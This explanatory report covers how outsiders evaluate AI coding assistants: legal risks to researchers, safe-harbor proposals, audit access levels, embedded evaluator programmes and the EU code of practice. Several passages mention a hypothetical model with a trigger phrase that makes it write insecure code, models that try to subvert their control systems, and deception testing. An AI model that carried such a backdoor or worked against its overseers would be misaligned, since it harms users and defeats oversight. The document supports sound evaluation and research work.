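Despite its name, Copilot Arena did not include Copilot among its ten models, because GitHub does not offer Copilot's completion model through an API. The study can help a company choose a model for a coding assistant, but not decide whether to buy Copilot or Cursor, because those products' results also depend on how they assemble context and what filters they apply.

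Chi and colleagues also show how much that surrounding software can matter. Like GitHub, they found that general chat models often repeat existing code when asked to fill a gap. They asked the models to repeat some of the code around the gap, then removed the repeated code automatically. On a gap-filling benchmark, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and one Llama model's from 7.4% to 49%. How well a vendor solves this problem could easily change which model looks best.

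Using the extension also feels different from using a commercial product. Users typically waited about a second for a pair of completions, while Copilot's server responds in under 200 milliseconds on average. Users of the extension were less likely to vote when the wait was longer, and cast only about one vote for every 390 suggestions served. Copilot users in GitHub's study accepted about one in four of the completions they saw. Users clearly ignored most of what the extension offered, although the comparison is rough because it may have served many suggestions that nobody looked at.

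Academic logs are not fully open either. Users of the extension decide whether the researchers may store their code, and the team has released only a small set of hand-checked examples. Other researchers can't reanalyse the rest, but the extension is open source, so they can run their own version and recruit their own users.

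## Legal risk, safe harbors and access by agreement

Researchers who observe developers or build their own assistant can stay within the vendors' terms. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, forbids scripts, so a researcher who wants 5,000 completions from the editor has to request them by hand or break the contract. If the researcher runs a script, Anysphere could close the account or sue for breach of contract. American computer-crime law might also apply, and a conference could reject the paper.

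### Losing the account

Account suspension is the most likely penalty, because the vendor can impose it without going to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In one case they described, an artist tested whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarises existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refunds and banned credit cards and email addresses, so continuing the tests cost hundreds of dollars.

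No vendor is publicly known to have suspended or sued a researcher for testing a coding assistant. This is somewhat reassuring about Copilot, since several teams have published large scripted tests of it. It is weaker evidence about Cursor, which has stricter terms and fewer such tests. Some suspensions may also have gone unreported, because a team that lost its account halfway through might never publish.

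Losing an account does more damage when it is also used for other work. A GitHub account often holds a researcher's own projects as well as a Copilot subscription, and a laboratory may use its OpenAI or Anthropic account for all its other work. According to Longpre and colleagues, this risk makes researchers delay or narrow their tests. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up the idea.

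### Breach of contract

A vendor can win a contract case even when computer-crime law doesn't help it. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn. In a preliminary ruling in April 2022, a federal appeals court sided with hiQ on computer-crime law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

But hiQ ran a business on the data it copied. A researcher who collects 5,000 completions through a paid subscription costs the vendor very little, and courts normally award damages only for actual losses. The vendor could claim that a critical paper drove customers away, but it would have to show that the script, rather than the findings, caused the loss. The cost of defending a lawsuit is a bigger threat than the likely damages, especially for a student without a university's lawyers.

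Benchmark clauses are riskier in this respect because publication is itself the breach and leads more directly to lost sales. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 may give American researchers some protection. It voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or "performance assessments" of what they bought. Because the law protects individuals, it could help someone with a personal subscription but is much less likely to help a company that has signed Cognition's enterprise terms.

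### Computer-crime law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It also lets companies sue over some violations. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms might count as exceeding authorised access.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before anyone had prosecuted them. They wanted to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender, which meant giving the sites false information in breach of their terms. On 27 March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the Act "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites", as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

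The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the Act violated the researchers' freedom of speech. He dismissed the case as moot, but the law professor Eric Goldman argued that the researchers had still won (summary reposted by Dissent, 2020, in *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*). The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. The consultancy DisputeSoft also points out that the judge expected website owners to remain free to enforce their terms in civil lawsuits.

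The Supreme Court interpreted the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they use a permitted part for a forbidden purpose.

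A scripted test of Cursor looks similar. The researcher has paid for completions and may request them, but does so in a forbidden way. However, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can make part of a computer off limits. A vendor could therefore argue that its terms deny scripts any access at all, though this argument would probably fail after *Van Buren*.

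Legal risk rises sharply once a vendor tells a researcher to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher whose account has been closed should therefore not open another to finish the test.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The department also said that breaking a website's terms is not by itself enough for criminal charges. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can withdraw it.

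A test of whether Copilot resists prompt injection fits the policy well, because it looks for a flaw in the product. A count of insecure completions fits less well, because those flaws are in the customer's code. A study of how often Copilot's code works doesn't fit, though few prosecutors would be likely to bring a case over one.

### Bypassing technical locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It could affect someone who breaks the protection on a plugin to see how it assembles context, but it has little bearing on someone who only requests completions.

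Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which activities to exempt from the ban. One exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device. Researchers may break the protection on a plugin on their own laptop to look for security flaws, but they would need the vendor's authorisation to do this on its servers. The exemption doesn't protect them from a contract claim.

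In 2023 a petitioner asked for a further exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, including the power to close accounts, and that an exemption would not remove those difficulties. The refusal doesn't make such research illegal, and it is doubtful whether sending a model unusual prompts counts as bypassing a digital lock. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

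### Ethics boards and publishers

Ethics boards at American universities review research on people, so they would review an experiment with developers but normally not a script that only requests code. A researcher who wants the university's approval to break a contract may therefore have to ask its lawyers, who are likely to be cautious.

Compliance with terms of use can also come up at publication. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors whether they have respected the licences and terms of use of the material they relied on. An honest author who had operated Cursor by script would have to explain why the test was justified. Reviewers don't seem to ask for this explanation often, since the scripted studies of Copilot were published without discussing GitHub's terms.

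### A proposal for safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who does research in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claims for bypassing technical locks, and waive any of its terms that forbid the work.

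Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer independent review of access applications and a transparent appeals process, and would restore accounts it had wrongly restricted. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

Researchers would also have to test only the agreed systems, avoid disrupting them, leave other people's data alone and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection, so an attacker would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher.

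Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company is not the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the right to make that judgement alone. A researcher who published a result that embarrassed such a company would depend on its judgement for protection.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher and an attacker can send identical requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies could still choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

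A legal safe harbor would also remove the contract problem for a scripted test of Cursor, though it would not give the researcher an interface, higher rate limits or the model's version. The 90-day wait suits a dangerous vulnerability better than a benchmark, because vendors update their models so often that by the end of it the results could describe a model nobody uses any more. A study of correctness reveals no vulnerability and shouldn't have to wait, but the rules would need to exempt it explicitly.

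### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor for security research to cover "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. They found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

GitHub added a legal safe harbor to its bug bounty programme in 2019, two years before Copilot's preview. GitHub promises not to sue researchers who follow the programme's rules, and it waives terms that conflict with research done under those rules. The programme covers flaws in GitHub's own products. An attack that makes Copilot leak a user's private files would qualify, but an SQL injection vulnerability in code that Copilot generates probably wouldn't.

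As of December 2026, no vendor of a coding assistant appears to have adopted both promises in full. Individual contracts may offer some protection instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbor into each agreement between a company and an outside evaluator, so that evaluators don't narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of legal trouble. According to the paper, this could make agreements more complex and expensive to negotiate. These safe harbors also would not protect researchers who have no agreement.

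*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "safe harbor" differently, to mean lighter penalties for organisations that find, disclose and correct their own violations. This protects the company under audit rather than the auditor.

### Why vendors set limits

Vendors can control load and cost with usage limits, but they also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their model's answers. They can't tell a benchmark from distillation by volume alone, because some academic tests use enough prompts to distill a model. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and the largest scripted study of Copilot used 124,800 prompts.

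Testing a model differs from copying it more in the content of the prompts than in their volume. Those 124,800 prompts were variations on only 200 tasks, which would make poor training data. A vendor can also forbid training competing models, as Anysphere does, and still allow tests. A ban on scripts mostly deters people who obey contracts, and a competitor willing to copy a model may not obey them.

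Preventing abuse is a stronger reason for vendors to restrict access. They need a quick way to stop spammers, attackers and people who resell access, and they can't investigate every account first. Longpre and colleagues accept this, so the safe harbor they propose would depend on what the researcher did and include an appeal. Vendors would still have to pay people to handle the appeals.

Companies also keep information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Although this is a good reason not to publish a model's internals, it is a weak reason to stop outsiders from collecting completions, which any subscriber can already see.

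### How much access an audit needs

Longpre and colleagues mainly want outsiders to be able to test released systems safely. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need white-box and "outside-the-box" access. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to see what behaviour emerges. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

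One argument against relying on black-box tests is that auditors can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so a model may pass and still fail badly on an untried one. Another is that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately and gives them little help in explaining or fixing a failure. White-box methods can search for harmful inputs more efficiently because they use the model's internal calculations to guide the search. A company can keep the weights secure by letting auditors run these methods on the company's machines.

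Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument to the period before release. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company developing it, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Tests of the finished model could not show whether monitoring had covered every internal use.

For a coding assistant, the argument applies most clearly to rare or hidden failures. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a comment contains a particular phrase. Random testing would almost certainly miss this, while an auditor with the weights would have a better chance of finding it. Answering questions about copying requires the training data, which is why GitHub could count copied suggestions and outsiders couldn't.

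Many of a buyer's questions don't require access to the model's weights. To estimate how often Copilot completes a function correctly, a tester needs realistic projects, enough requests and a way to judge the answers, and the weights would add little. But testers don't yet have good black-box access, because they can't easily send completion requests at scale or see which input the model received.

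For these products, the most useful extra information is also the least sensitive. A vendor could include with each response the model version, the final prompt and any filter applied to the response. Testers could then tell whether a poor result came from a weak model or badly chosen context, without seeing any weights. A version number reveals very little, but vendors might object to revealing their prompts because competitors could copy them.

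Even full access to the weights would not be enough to judge Claude Code or Cursor, because the harness matters too. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, made this point about agents in October.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected outsiders work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

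METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. The company therefore has a stake in what it decides, much as companies do when they judge whether research was done in good faith, a power that Longpre and colleagues criticised.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than the one EconoTimes describes, perhaps because the two accounts concern different agreements. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it included a table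 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. The company refused to give the committee the full report, even though White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

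According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. Readers have to take much of the evidence for this on trust. METR is allowed to state where evidence is missing, which helps readers judge how far to trust the finding but doesn't let them check it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization has a defined task, and the terms differ.

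Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will see the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, and each team member needs OpenAI's approval. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

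OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. This is a large gap because no other outsider can test them. But Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

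Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

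METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, for example while it fixes a problem they have found.

Critics argue that this is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also used the phrase "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships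 with the assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Funding for evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it, which is one reason Transluce's refusal of payment matters. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

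### What an unaffiliated academic gets

A university researcher with a personal subscription sees far less than these evaluators, but can often publish more of the evidence.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Academic with a subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models, selected tests and records | The product as sold |
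| Who approves the tester | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nobody |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | No review by the vendor, but its terms apply |
| Can others repeat the work? | Only with similar access | Partly, on released models | Often, until the product changes |

Pearce and colleagues could publish every completion they collected from Copilot, so anyone can dispute how they judged the code. METR can't publish the evidence behind its main conclusions about Anthropic. The academic study's claims about a product on sale can therefore be easier to check, even though its researchers had much less access.

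The academic also has little chance of getting access through the company. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' research access programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that people with connections at OpenAI seemed to get access more easily. Embedded evaluation could make this worse if companies treat access for a few chosen organisations as a substitute for wider access. Transluce tries to prevent this by supporting more access for other researchers and stating that embedded assessments can't replace public scrutiny.

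The assessments described here examine how powerful models behave and how companies control them, areas where the possible harm is greater than in routine coding. None tests whether Codex or Claude Code writes secure, correct code for customers. Coding assistants could benefit indirectly because they often run on the same models, but nobody has announced a comparable arrangement for Copilot's completions.

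### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has written some of these protections into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules on evaluators are in the safety and security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, those the Act describes as having systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

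Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator despite searching early. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API or on their own premises.

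The code also includes something close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators over their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is about six weeks, or roughly half the usual 90-day wait.

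An academic can apply for this access but has no right to it, because the companies set the selection criteria and need to admit only an adequate number of evaluators. The promise covers only evaluators given access in this way, so someone who runs a script on Cursor without applying would still be subject to Anysphere's ordinary terms.

The code covers only some coding products. The models in Claude Code and Codex probably fall under it, since the Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GitHub's specialised completion model is probably far smaller, because it has to answer in a fraction of a second. The chapter also concentrates on risks such as biological weapons, loss of control and large cyberattacks. An evaluator could use it to study whether an agent helps criminals break into computers, but could not so easily use it to find out how often Copilot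 writes code that leaves a database open to attack.

The EU's older 2009 directive on computer programs may help more with plugins. It lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract can't take this right away. A researcher in Germany can therefore examine how Cursor behaves on a laptop with more confidence than a researcher in Texas can. But the directive doesn't oblige Anysphere to let its servers answer a script's requests.
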